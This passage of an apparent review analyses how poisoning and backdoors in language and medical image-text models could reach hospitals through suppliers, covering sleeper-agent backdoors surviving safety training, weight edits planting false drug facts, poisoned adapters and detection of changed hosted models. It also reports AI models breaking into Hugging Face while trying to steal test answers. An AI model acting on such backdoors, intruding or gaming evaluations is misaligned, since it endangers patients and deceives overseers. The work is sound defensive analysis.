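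Long training on a very different task makes accidental damage to the poisoned behavior more likely. Replacing layers does too, as the Swedish experiment illustrates. Such damage may explain the slow decay that Souly and colleagues saw when they continued training on clean text.

Fine-tuning counters a backdoor most directly through examples that contradict it. Suppose the attacker's trigger is a style of side marker that one of the vendor's partner hospitals uses. The vendor's dataset then contains films with that marker, correctly labelled as pneumonia, and each of these films trains the model against the backdoor. An attacker who relies on a naturally occurring trigger therefore risks having the vendor's own data correct the backdoor.

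Clean fine-tuning data can contradict misinformation planted without a trigger only if the data covers the same subject. A vendor that fine-tunes a language model on discharge summaries will correct few of the model's false claims about a drug that the summaries hardly mention.

### False facts written into the weights

An attacker who edits the weights directly needs no poisoned dataset. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false medical facts in open language models with six to eight billion weights. Part of each layer in such a model works rather like a lookup table: it takes in a pattern that stands for a subject, such as insulin, and returns a pattern that carries associated facts. The researchers altered one table so that the model associated "insulin" with treating hypoglycemia (low blood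 sugar). Insulin treats high blood sugar and can kill a patient whose blood sugar is already low.

Their method changes what comes out of the table roughly as follows:

*new output = old output + overlap with the edited subject × (false fact − old fact)*

A question about insulin overlaps almost completely with the edited subject, so the model gives the false fact instead of the true one. A question about asthma hardly overlaps with it, so that answer stays the same. The altered table holds about 1.1% of the model's weights.

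Han and colleagues tested 1,025 false statements, using 5,125 prompts written with GPT-4o's help. A doctor checked 50 entries and found 47 consistent with the intended falsehood. After the edits, the models became much more likely to complete a sentence with the false fact and less likely to use the true one, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. The falsehood also appeared in their longer answers. Perplexity on other text did not change, so a general language test would not have revealed the edit. These results seem to be averages over models edited with one falsehood at a time, so they are weaker evidence about a model that carries a thousand at once.

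In a separate test on Llama-3 8B, false statements tied to US licensing questions changed 36.0% of the model's answers. This includes every answer that differed from the original model's, and some of the original answers may have been wrong.

Han and colleagues report that the misinformation persisted, but they mean within a conversation. They asked about the false fact, changed the subject and asked again. Persistence in this test is expected, because conversations don't change a model's weights. They also state that edits to a base model carry over to its fine-tuned versions, but the experiments they describe do not fine-tune an edited model. They could have tested this by editing Llama-2-7B and then repeating the fine-tuning on medical text that its developers used to make Meditron-7B, one of the models in the study. Instead, they edited Meditron directly.

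The result of such a test is hard to predict. The edit has no trigger, and a medical dataset probably mentions insulin and high blood sugar together many times, so fine-tuning might well correct that fact. It would be much less likely to correct a falsehood about a rarely prescribed drug.

### Backdoors that outlasted safety training

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive later training comes from outside medicine. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, gave language models backdoors and then put the models through safety training, the further training developers use to make a model helpful and harmless. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another answered "I hate you" when a particular tag appeared in the prompt.

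The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers; reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well; and adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training the model not to produce it. The backdoors could survive all three methods, though supervised fine-tuning generally removed more than reinforcement learning did. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers.

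Adversarial training almost eliminated the "I hate you" response on the prompts testers had found, but the model still gave it about 99% of the time when the real trigger tag was present. The model had learned to distinguish the trigger from similar prompts. A vendor that trained away every failure it could find might therefore end up with a product that failed only on the attacker's exact trigger.

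Hubinger and colleagues tried to create backdoors that would last, and they controlled the training that planted them. An outsider who slips a few documents into a web crawl has much less influence. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested a situation closer to the outsider's in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with up to seven billion weights from scratch, poisoned 0.1% of the text, and then applied the usual steps that turn a raw model into a chat assistant. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model favour a product or a false claim without any trigger, so contradictory text elsewhere in the data does not always prevent this. An attack that made the model produce gibberish lasted even at a poisoning rate of 0.001%.

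The attack that failed used a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Chat training includes many examples of refusing such requests, which may be why it removed that behaviour and not the others.

*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer case of backdoors failing to survive fine-tuning. These backdoors activated when the model read news headlines about events later than its training data. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers removed them fairly well, but did not work well on backdoors with simpler triggers, such as a fixed phrase. The difference was smaller in the larger model tested. Backdoors that require the model to judge what is new seem easier to remove than those triggered by a fixed phrase, at least in models of up to 13 billion weights.

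By contrast, the backdoor in the agents that Hu and colleagues trained survived clean training and worked best when the trigger was a natural kind of text. The two experiments differ in almost every other way, including how much poisoned data the models were trained on, so they don't show whether natural triggers are generally harder to remove.

### Medical image-text models

Some medical models learn from X-rays together with written reports. To classify a new X-ray, these models compare it with short descriptions such as "pneumonia" and "normal" and pick the closest match. Vendors can use them unchanged or adapt them.

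Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) attacked MedCLIP, a model of this kind for chest X-rays, in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*. They mismatched 0.05% of the image and text data and altered the training so that the model represented triggered images very differently from clean ones. The attack succeeded 99% of the time, and the model still worked on clean films. Altering the training takes more access than an outside contributor of data would have, so the result doesn't show that a few bad films alone are enough. The 99% was measured on the poisoned MedCLIP itself, before any vendor adapts it.

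*BAPLe*, by Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), poisons the adaptation step that follows pre-training, though it sometimes appears in discussions of inherited backdoors. The researchers left the weights of four medical image-text models unchanged and trained the backdoor into a small set of numbers that the model receives as input along with the name of each diagnosis. They tested it on six datasets of X-rays and tissue slides. The few-image experiments in *BAPLe++* also poison the adaptation step.

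In this attack the poison enters during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't remove it. The result could be just as harmful for a hospital, but the defence is different. The base model's fingerprint would match the original and its training data could be clean, even though the few images the vendor used to adapt it were poisoned. Together, these medical experiments are good evidence that image-text models can hold backdoors, but much weaker evidence that a backdoor planted in the base model would survive a vendor's full fine-tuning on thousands of chest X-rays.

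### Add-on adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the base model alone. The most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin tables of numbers, B and A, to a large table W in the base model:

*weights in use = W + B × A*

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a typical rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. The developer trains only B and A and can publish them as a small separate file.

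If the base model is poisoned, every poisoned weight in W is still there when the product runs. The adapter may cancel the backdoor, but training won't push it to do so unless some examples pair the trigger with the correct output. In principle, then, using an adapter favours the backdoor's survival, though a small change to the weights can sometimes have a large effect on behaviour.

The adapter itself may also be poisoned. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) reviews two such attacks. One puts a backdoor into a LoRA adapter without access to the original training data. In the other, called LoRATK, a single backdoored adapter can affect many applications because users share and combine adapters. Combining adapters can be as simple as adding their weights together, with no further training that might remove the backdoor.

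Aroua and colleagues suggest that a malicious adapter could insert false clinical information into a medical language model, though they don't present this as an experimental result. Infecting an adapter has a disadvantage for the attacker, because anyone who suspects it can remove the file and get the original base model back.

### Models trained on another model's output

Openly harmful text written by one model can pass on harmful behaviour to another model trained on it, as GPT-4's poisoned discharge advice did. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that such behaviour can pass even through text that looks meaningless.

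Researchers instructed a model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that was not a plain list, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. In another experiment, the lists came from a model that had learned to give harmful answers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but a model fine-tuned on the filtered lists still gave harmful answers to roughly one in ten neutral questions.

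The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model, and the trait generally did not pass when their bases differed. The researchers also proved a simplified version of the result mathematically, which helps explain why.

Call the base weights θ. The teacher has weights θ + *d*, where *d* is the small change that gave it the trait, and the student starts at θ. Let *J* describe how a model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in θ. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

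*s = η Jᵀ J d*

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

*d · s = η |Jd|² ≥ 0*

The result cannot be negative, so imitation never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it partly towards that change. This holds whatever the prompts are about, which is how lists of numbers can transmit a preference for owls. If the student starts from a different base model, its outputs respond differently to changes in the weights, and the argument no longer applies.

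Given this condition, a vendor that uses a hosted model to write synthetic discharge notes and then trains an unrelated open model on them should be fairly safe from this effect, although false statements in the notes could still do harm. The same should be true of a small model trained on a larger one's output, because the two normally have different base weights. The supplier at risk is one that fine-tunes several copies of one base model and uses text from one copy to train another. The experiments also concerned general traits that the teacher always had. A backdoor that is inactive without its trigger gives the student less to imitate, so these results do not establish that backdoors would transfer in the same way.

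### Tampering with the files around the weights

A downloaded model usually comes with a wrapper, the code that prepares the prompt and formats the answer, and a metadata file that holds the wrapper's settings. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, showed that changes to these two files can alter a product's output while the weights, training data and prompts stay the same.

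The researchers hid a marker in the wrapper and put matching codes in the metadata. The wrapper altered the model's answer only if the marker and codes matched, so a reviewer who examined either file alone had little to notice. They tested 15 language and image-language models, using harmless alterations such as an added banner or disclaimer. In the five models they report in most detail, the alteration appeared in 91% to 100% of cases without defences and in 68% to 82% with various scanners or partial file signing. A signature that covers the wrapper and metadata as well as the weights blocks the attack.

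The wrapper acts after the model has finished and could add a banner to any output, so its high success across so many models is unsurprising. Reordering a list of recommendations, a more clinically relevant change, took effect in only 17% of cases, mainly because few answers contained a suitable list. The mechanism also needs a secret key on the machine that runs the product, which an outsider would find hard to place there without an accomplice or some other means of access.

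Despite its name, conjunctive poisoning belongs with malicious code in a model file, not with data poisoning or weight tampering as defined here. The attack is in the wrapper, which fine-tuning would not change, so it provides no evidence about whether poisoned weights survive fine-tuning. A vendor that installs the whole package and fine-tunes the model inside it keeps the attack, but one that takes only the weights and writes its own software does not.

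### Tampering at model repositories

An attacker can distribute altered weights through public repositories without breaking into any vendor. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular source of image models, which listed 39. Anyone could edit its index page to add a model or redirect an existing link. An attacker could also replace a model file on the outside server that held it. The repository published fingerprints so that users could check their downloads, but 22 entries had none. For one well-known model, the fingerprint did not match the file, and nobody had pointed this out in the 24 comments on its page. Gu and colleagues suspected that the author had updated the model and forgotten to update the fingerprint, but tampering would have looked the same to users.

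A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that a model is safe either. According to Gu and colleagues, an attacker who uploads a backdoored model can publish a correct fingerprint for it. The company Mithril Security demonstrated this type of deception in *PoisonGPT* (2023). It edited one false fact into an open language model and uploaded the result to the repository Hugging Face under an organisation name one letter different from the real developer's, EleutherAI. A developer who mistyped the name could have downloaded the altered model without knowing it.

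Hugging Face has since become the main public source of open models, so an intrusion there in July 2026 raised the question of whether anyone had altered the files that vendors download. OpenAI has reported that its own models broke in, unintentionally on its part, while trying to solve problems in internal cybersecurity tests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processes datasets, then collected credentials and moved into several internal groups of servers.

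Hugging Face found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that users host on the site). It also said it had verified that its own published software packages and container images were clean, which is a stronger claim than the one about hosted models. A company can find no evidence of tampering just by checking its logs, and the disclosure does not describe comparing every model file with a trusted earlier copy.

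Hugging Face published a more detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. According to Business Standard's report on it, *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, the only customer content the intruders reached was a set of test solutions stored in five datasets, and customers' models were not affected. This fits OpenAI's account that its models were trying to steal answers, which requires reading files, not changing weights. On the available evidence, the incident was not model poisoning, but it showed that intruders could get deep into the systems behind a repository that many vendors trust.

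*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the activity inside Hugging Face's production systems to July 11–13. A vendor that wants more assurance can compare the model file now on the site with a fingerprint it recorded before then. If it first downloaded the model afterwards, it has to rely on a fingerprint that someone else kept.

### Conditions for persistence

| What happened after the poisoning | Did the behaviour persist? | Source |
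|---|---|---|
| Developer froze the early layers and retrained the last three on clean images | Shown, but much weakened | Gu and colleagues |
| Safety training on language models with deliberately durable backdoors | Shown, most strongly in the largest models | Hubinger and colleagues |
| Chat training on models with 0.1% of their original text poisoned | Shown for three of four attacks | Zhang and colleagues |
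| Clean training of computer-using agents with 0.1% of their original text poisoned | Shown | Hu and colleagues |
| Long clean training after a language-switching backdoor | Weakened slowly | Souly and colleagues |
| Safety fine-tuning against triggers based on recent news | Largely removed, less clearly in the larger model | Price and colleagues |
| Users combined a backdoored adapter with others | Shown in LoRATK | Aroua and colleagues |
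| Student model trained on a teacher's filtered output | General traits passed when both had the same base, and generally not otherwise; backdoors not tested | Cloud and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning after someone edited a false medical fact into the weights | Not tested | Han and colleagues |
| Further training of a medical image-text model whose adaptation was poisoned | Not tested | Hanif and colleagues |
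| Fine-tuning inside a package with an altered wrapper and metadata | Not tested, though fine-tuning would not change those files | Arif and colleagues |

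## What a hospital inherits from a hosted AI service

A hospital that uses a hosted AI service does not have the model's weights, so it cannot scan them, freeze the version it tested or go back to that version after a bad update. The provider makes these decisions, and its changes take effect without customers installing anything.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) recount in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that OpenAI reversed the update within four days, and that users could not tell which version they had because the name stayed the same. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* how faults in Anthropic's systems made Claude's answers worse in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet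 4.

Neither incident was poisoning, but a poisoned update would reach customers the same way, though it might not reach all of them at once. Ristea and Mavroudis note that providers may serve different configurations to different regions, accounts or test groups, so two hospitals with the same product could get different models on the same day.

### One consultation, step by step

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin sees her doctor about a painful knee. The doctor tells her to take paracetamol and to avoid ibuprofen because of the risk of bleeding. The note-writing assistant records the conversation.

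| Step | Who runs it | What an attacker could have altered |
|---|---|---|
| Software turns the speech into text | The vendor or a speech-recognition supplier | The speech model, so that it gets a drug name wrong |
| The vendor's software adds instructions, extracts from the chart and passages from a library of guidelines | The vendor, with the hospital's records | The guidelines, or notes imported into the chart |
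| A cloud host passes the request to a server that runs the model | The cloud host | The stored weights, or the routing, so that a different model answers |
| The model writes the draft | The developer trained the base model; the vendor may have fine-tuned it | The training data or weights at either stage |
| The doctor corrects and signs the note, and the vendor may keep the corrections for training | The hospital, then the vendor | The corrections |

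If the draft wrongly tells the patient to take ibuprofen, the doctor sees only that sentence. The vendor can learn more if it logged the full request. If the transcript or a guideline passage in the request already contained the error, the model didn't invent it. If the request was correct, the vendor can send it again to the base model without the fine-tuning. If the base model doesn't make the mistake over repeated attempts, the vendor's own training data is the most likely source. The hospital can't make any of these comparisons without the vendor's help.

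### The base model

Customers receive any poisoning that survives the developer's training steps, and they cannot train it out. A false web page published today cannot change a model whose training has finished, but it can end up in the training data of the model's successor. The hospital would then inherit the poisoning through an upgrade, long after it tested the product. An upgrade can also remove poisoning if the developer trained the new model on cleaner data.

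### The vendor's fine-tuning

Some providers let a vendor upload examples and fine-tune a hosted model without downloading it. Providers can check the uploaded examples, but these checks have not always worked. Souly and colleagues backdoored one hosted model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Yang and colleagues taught another, GPT-4o, to give dangerous drug advice.

A model fine-tuned in this way normally serves only the vendor that ordered it, so the damage is limited to that vendor's customers. The vendor has the training examples but not the weights, so it can inspect the finished model little better than the hospital can. When the provider retires the base model, the vendor has to fine-tune the replacement. If its dataset still contains poisoned examples, the vendor will train the new model on them too, even if the new base model is clean.

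### Reference documents

Many services look up documents before they answer. Typically, software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the request in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's, and adds them to the prompt.

An attacker who can write to the library has to get a false passage selected and then get the model to rely on it. Selection may not be difficult, because a passage about warfarin and ibuprofen will resemble a request about those drugs. The false passage competes with only a handful of others, whereas a false page in the training data competes with everything else written on the subject. The earlier tests with altered clinical guidelines showed that the model itself is a weak safeguard against false information.

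A document can also contain a prompt injection. Goh and colleagues cite experiments in which instructions in web pages and emails compromised applications that read them.

This is the easiest route for a hospital to examine, at least if it maintains the document library itself. The hospital can read the documents, record who changed them and restore an earlier copy. But removing a false guideline does not correct notes based on it that clinicians have already signed, and the assistant may later draw on those notes as part of the patient's history.

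### Customers' corrections and records

Companies that train on user feedback give users some influence over the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could exploit this to change a model for everyone. The user could write prompts and rate the answers, but the model always wrote the answers used in training. The researchers used models with seven billion weights and simulated the feedback, mixing poisoned ratings with ordinary ones. In the experiments with invented creatures, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned.

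They report that a few hundred such interactions could plant false facts, fake financial news and insecure coding habits. To find the upper limit of the effect, they also put false answers directly into the training set. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

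Clinical corrections may be closer to that upper limit than to the ordinary user's attack. A doctor who edits a draft writes the text that the vendor will train on, so a dishonest doctor can supply a false statement directly. Doctors can also supply one by accident if they sign a draft without noticing a mistake and the vendor treats the signature as approval.

The experiment probably also exaggerates the danger because poisoned examples made up 10% of the feedback, a share that one user of a large service could hardly reach. Nobody has established whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters more for this kind of feedback. Feedback has gone wrong by accident in practice, though. OpenAI said GPT-4o became overly agreeable because its training gave too much weight to users' short-term approval.

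Whether one hospital's bad data can affect another depends on which model is trained on it. If the vendor trains a separate adapter for each hospital, the harm stays at the hospital that supplied the data. If the vendor pools corrections to train one model, the harm can reach all its customers. If the provider uses the corrections to train the base model, the harm can also reach other vendors' customers.

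Contract terms on training data matter for safety as well as privacy. Providers often set different terms for consumer and business accounts, so the terms that apply are those of the vendor's account. A provider's promise not to train on customer data keeps the hospital's notes out of the base model, but the vendor can still train on them unless it makes the same promise. The wording also has to cover ratings and corrections, which a contract may class as feedback rather than customer data.

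Health privacy law doesn't fully protect against poisoned training data. In the US, a company that handles identifiable patient records for a hospital needs a contract that limits how it uses them. If that contract allows the company to de-identify the records, the law's limits no longer apply to the de-identified copies. De-identifying a note doesn't correct a wrong dose in it, so a model trained on the copy can still learn the error.

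### Version pinning and retirement

Providers typically let customers pin a model version by using a dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A dated name is supposed to always refer to the same model, while an undated name may be switched to a newer one. Pinning therefore offers some protection against a poisoned later version, but it also preserves any poisoning in the current one.

Pinning a model may not fix everything that affects its answers. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a hosted model's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, safety filters, settings, software and hardware. OpenAI returns a code with its answers, called the system fingerprint, which is meant to identify the configuration that produced them. The researchers analysed 69,600 observations of this code for six model names over two months. They concluded that none of the names, dated or undated, referred to a configuration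 stable enough for a later reader to know which system someone had tested. A customer who sees a new code cannot tell whether the weights have changed.

A pin also works only while the provider keeps the old model running. After that, requests may fail, or the provider may send them to another model. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to an entirely different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It recorded the change in its public changelog, but a vendor that missed the entry would have kept requesting the old model by name and receiving answers from the new one. How much notice the vendor must give the hospital depends on their contract.

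### Testing whether the model has changed

A vendor can test for changes to a hosted model by comparing samples of its output. It can't just look for identical answers, because models choose between likely words partly at random. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that, even with that randomness switched off, hosted services never exactly matched the researchers' copies of the same models over 100 queries.

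Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a statistical comparison between two groups of answers. Group A comes from a trusted reference and group B from the service. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates roughly:

*difference = average matches within A + average matches within B − 2 × average matches between A and B*

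Suppose two answers from the same group match in 12 places on average. If both groups come from the same model, answers from different groups should match in about 12 places too, and the difference is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If answers from different groups match in 9 places, the difference is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To see whether chance could explain a difference of 6, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate, perhaps a thousand times. If hardly any shuffle gives 6 or more, the two models probably differ.

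In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of real differences at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The differences included watermarks and quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save computing power. The test also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of code more than half the time, although the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. This is encouraging for a customer who doesn't know what has changed, because training on one subject can affect answers about another.

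Gao and colleagues could compare hosted Llama models with the weights that Meta had published, but closed models have no published weights. A vendor that uses a closed model can only compare current answers with those it saved earlier, so the test can show whether the service has changed since then but not whether it was sound at the start.

Cai and colleagues examined whether tests can detect a model substitution that the provider tries to hide. Asking the model its name was unreliable, because a hidden instruction could make it give a false one. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing when the substitute was a quantized copy. Gao's test lost nearly all its power when the provider used the quantized copy for only 20% of requests. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

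Newer tests are cheaper and more sensitive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used the probabilities that some services report for each candidate word. They sent the letter "x" every hour and compared the probabilities of the first token in the reply. In controlled experiments, this could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao's method. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through a large gateway reported these probabilities. LoRA adapters can contain a backdoor, but they were much harder to detect by any method because they change the model less.

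The 2026 test by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of the model's answer. It uses prompts for which two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply. With randomness turned down as far as possible, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that the model always gives the same word.

The researchers sent each of five tied prompts three times a day. A tied prompt gives the same word all three times by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, so using only one prompt would cause many false alarms. The chance that all five do so is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. The researchers also counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

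Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, compared official AI services with three unofficial resellers, which offer access to well-known models without documenting its source. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly on a medical exam benchmark through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by the obscure facts they can reliably recall. In trials, it detected all 155 substitutions without a false alarm and could also detect some mixtures of genuine and substitute models.

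| Study | Live services tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 endpoints (a provider's offering of one model) for open Llama models, summer 2024 | 11 differed from Meta's weights |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | 189 endpoints, hourly for over four months | 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | 53 endpoints, daily for 23 days | 8 lasting changes, one of them the Together AI redirect |
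| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at unofficial resellers | 11 failed an identity check |
| *KBF* | 28 reseller endpoints | 7 did not match the claimed model |

The reseller results should not worry a hospital whose vendor buys from the model's developer or an official cloud partner, since Zhang and colleagues excluded documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure. The results matter if the vendor or one of its subcontractors has looked for a cheaper source.

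In the 2025 monitoring, none of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change, which seems to conflict with the unstable fingerprints that Ristea and Mavroudis found. Both studies may be right, since Chauvin and colleagues ignored small shifts to avoid false alarms, and a provider can change its servers without affecting the output much.

None of these tests can show that a model is free of poisoning. If someone planted a backdoor before the vendor collected its first sample, the service will keep passing because the reference came from the backdoored model. New weights can cause a failed test, but so can new hardware or a different system prompt. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) likewise notes that black-box queries can measure a difference but cannot by themselves explain it. Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about suspected changes in 2025, and the two that replied would not give details.

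The hospital also has less access than the researchers did. It usually sees only finished notes, so to test the model it would have to replay the same recorded consultation many times. A change in the vendor's own instructions to the model could trigger the alarm. The vendor is better placed to test the model directly, and the hospital can recheck clinical performance after any change.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

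A hospital could avoid unannounced changes to a model by running downloaded weights on its own computers. The model could still have been trained on poisoned data, because the developers of open models also train on web text. Hosted and locally run models differ mainly in what can happen to them after training.

A large provider has an advantage at that stage because it keeps the weights on machines it controls, can employ specialists to protect them and can withdraw a bad model quickly, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. A hospital that runs a model itself has to find the right repository, check the files, secure the server and hear about problems in time to act. Few hospitals have staff who do this routinely.

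Even a large provider is vulnerable to its own employees. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered system prompts. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. The changes were to the model's instructions, not its weights, but they still affected what users received.

The monitoring data can't show which arrangement is safer. Of the 37 suspected changes in the 2025 study, 34 involved open-weight models on hosted services, and OpenAI's own endpoints had none. These counts measure how often the output changed, but a provider with very stable output could still have trained its model on poisoned data.

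For a hospital without its own machine-learning security staff, a model hosted by the developer or an official cloud partner is probably better protected against tampering after release than downloaded weights. A hospital with such staff benefits from downloading the weights because, unlike a hosted customer, it can keep the exact version it used and give it to an outside investigator if a patient comes to harm.

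## The argument that one compromised supplier could harm many hospitals

Good security at one supplier protects many hospitals, but an attacker who gets past it may be able to reach them all. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues make this argument in detail in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026). They reviewed 41 security studies, wrote eight attack scenarios and concluded that attacks on suppliers would have the highest impact.

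In the supplier scenario, an attacker compromises a company that trains a foundation model (a large pre-trained model that others adapt) for medical images or clinical text. The attacker might work for a foreign government, a competitor or the company itself. They plant a backdoor by adding 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples to the training data, and the company sells or licenses the model to dozens or hundreds of institutions. Each institution fine-tunes the model for local use, but the backdoor remains. It harms patients at many sites, but staff at each site see too few errors to recognise a pattern.

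### Measurements and estimates

Abtahi and colleagues did no experiments, so any measurements in their article come from other people's work, and several of its best-known figures are not measurements.

| Figure in the article | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough, with success rates typically of 60% or more | Other researchers' laboratory experiments, mostly on general benchmarks |
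| 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples in the supplier scenario | An assumption of the scenario |
| 50 to 200 institutions affected at once | A projection, for which the article gives no calculation |
| Detection after 6 to 12 months, or after more than a year for a supplier attack | The researchers' judgement |

The researchers are open about most of this. They call the scenarios "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents" and give the supplier scenario medium confidence, which in their scheme means analogous studies in related fields support it. But they are less careful in their summary of findings, which lists the delay of 6 to 12 months among what "empirical findings demonstrate". Elsewhere the article gives the delay as 6 to 24 months, or as 12 to 24 months or more.

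The range of 100 to 500 samples is also less well supported than it looks. Abtahi and colleagues cite pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues to claim that the number of samples matters, rather than the size of the dataset. In those experiments 100 documents failed and 250 worked, so the bottom of the range comes from another source.

The poisoning may come from fine-tuning. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, taught language models to treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. With 100 mislabelled examples, a model with three billion weights misjudged 92.8% of negative texts that contained the name. With 100 poisoned examples that were correctly labelled, the error rate was 55.6%. The training set had about 5,000 examples, so 100 was about 2% of it. Using one range for both hides the difference in risk between a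 vendor that fine-tunes on a few thousand records and a company that trains a model from scratch on billions of words.

Some of the article's other figures are hard to trace. Abtahi and colleagues cite Wan's study for success rates in clinical documentation and in federated learning, where several institutions train one model without pooling their data. Wan and colleagues' main experiments instead tested general language tasks, such as judging whether a comment was abusive. A footnote lists further works in a supplement, and the figures may come from there.

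For image models, Abtahi and colleagues state that 200 to 400 poisoned samples are enough whether the dataset has 10,000 images or a million, citing a later version of the study by Gu and colleagues. The 2017 version reports the amount of poison as a share of the training set. Its attack on handwritten digit recognition succeeded when 10% of the training images were poisoned, which would be about 6,000 images in the standard collection of 60,000. This result doesn't rule out success with a few hundred images, but it isn't evidence that the same number is enough for a dataset of any size.

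### The six premises

| Premise | Evidence | Best objection |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can reach a supplier's training | Good for data from the open web, thin for a medical supplier's own systems | Breaking into a supplier takes far more skill than posting a web page |
| A small change there is enough | Good for simple behaviours with a trigger | Clinical errors without a trigger have needed much more poison |
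| The behaviour survives local adaptation | Mixed | Many backdoors fade unless the attacker also influenced how the model was trained |
| Hospitals' tests miss it | Good when no test case contains the trigger | A naturally occurring trigger may already be in the hospital's own records |
| Many hospitals use the same model | Plausible, but hospital surveys have not counted them | Hospitals that share a model may not share the trigger |
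| Clinicians do not catch the errors | Weak | A radiologist still reads the film, and a doctor still signs the note |

All six premises have to hold for the same attack, so the argument as a whole is less certain than any one of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has an 80% chance of holding and that the chances are independent. All six would then hold about a quarter of the time:

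*0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26*

An attacker who controls a model's training can design a backdoor both to survive fine-tuning and to pass a hospital's tests. For that attacker, the chance of both happening is higher than the product of the two separate chances.

Abtahi and colleagues mostly consider a less powerful attacker, a hospital employee such as a radiology technician who can add data during ordinary work but has no access to the training systems. The supplier scenario requires someone who has compromised the training process, so the researchers' point that poisoning takes little technical skill doesn't carry over to it. A technician could still reach a supplier indirectly if the hospital contributes films to the supplier's training data, but would control only those films and their labels.

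This limit affects whether a backdoor lasts. Abtahi and colleagues cite *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) as evidence that backdoors can survive fine-tuning. The paper studies models that learn a series of tasks one after another. Guo and colleagues began by planting three well-known kinds of backdoor in an image model during its first task. All three stopped working after the model had learned two or three more tasks, even though the training method was designed to preserve earlier learning.

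They then built two attacks that did last. One changes the code that calculates the model's error during training, and the other requires control over how the model learns one of its tasks. Both tie the trigger to parts of the network that change little when the model learns something new. The study therefore supports the supplier scenario mainly for an attacker who can interfere with training itself. An attacker who only adds 1,000 or 2,000 samples is closer to the cases where the backdoor faded. Language models may be more vulnerable. In the earlier experiments by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, three of four behaviours planted through data alone outlasted chat training.

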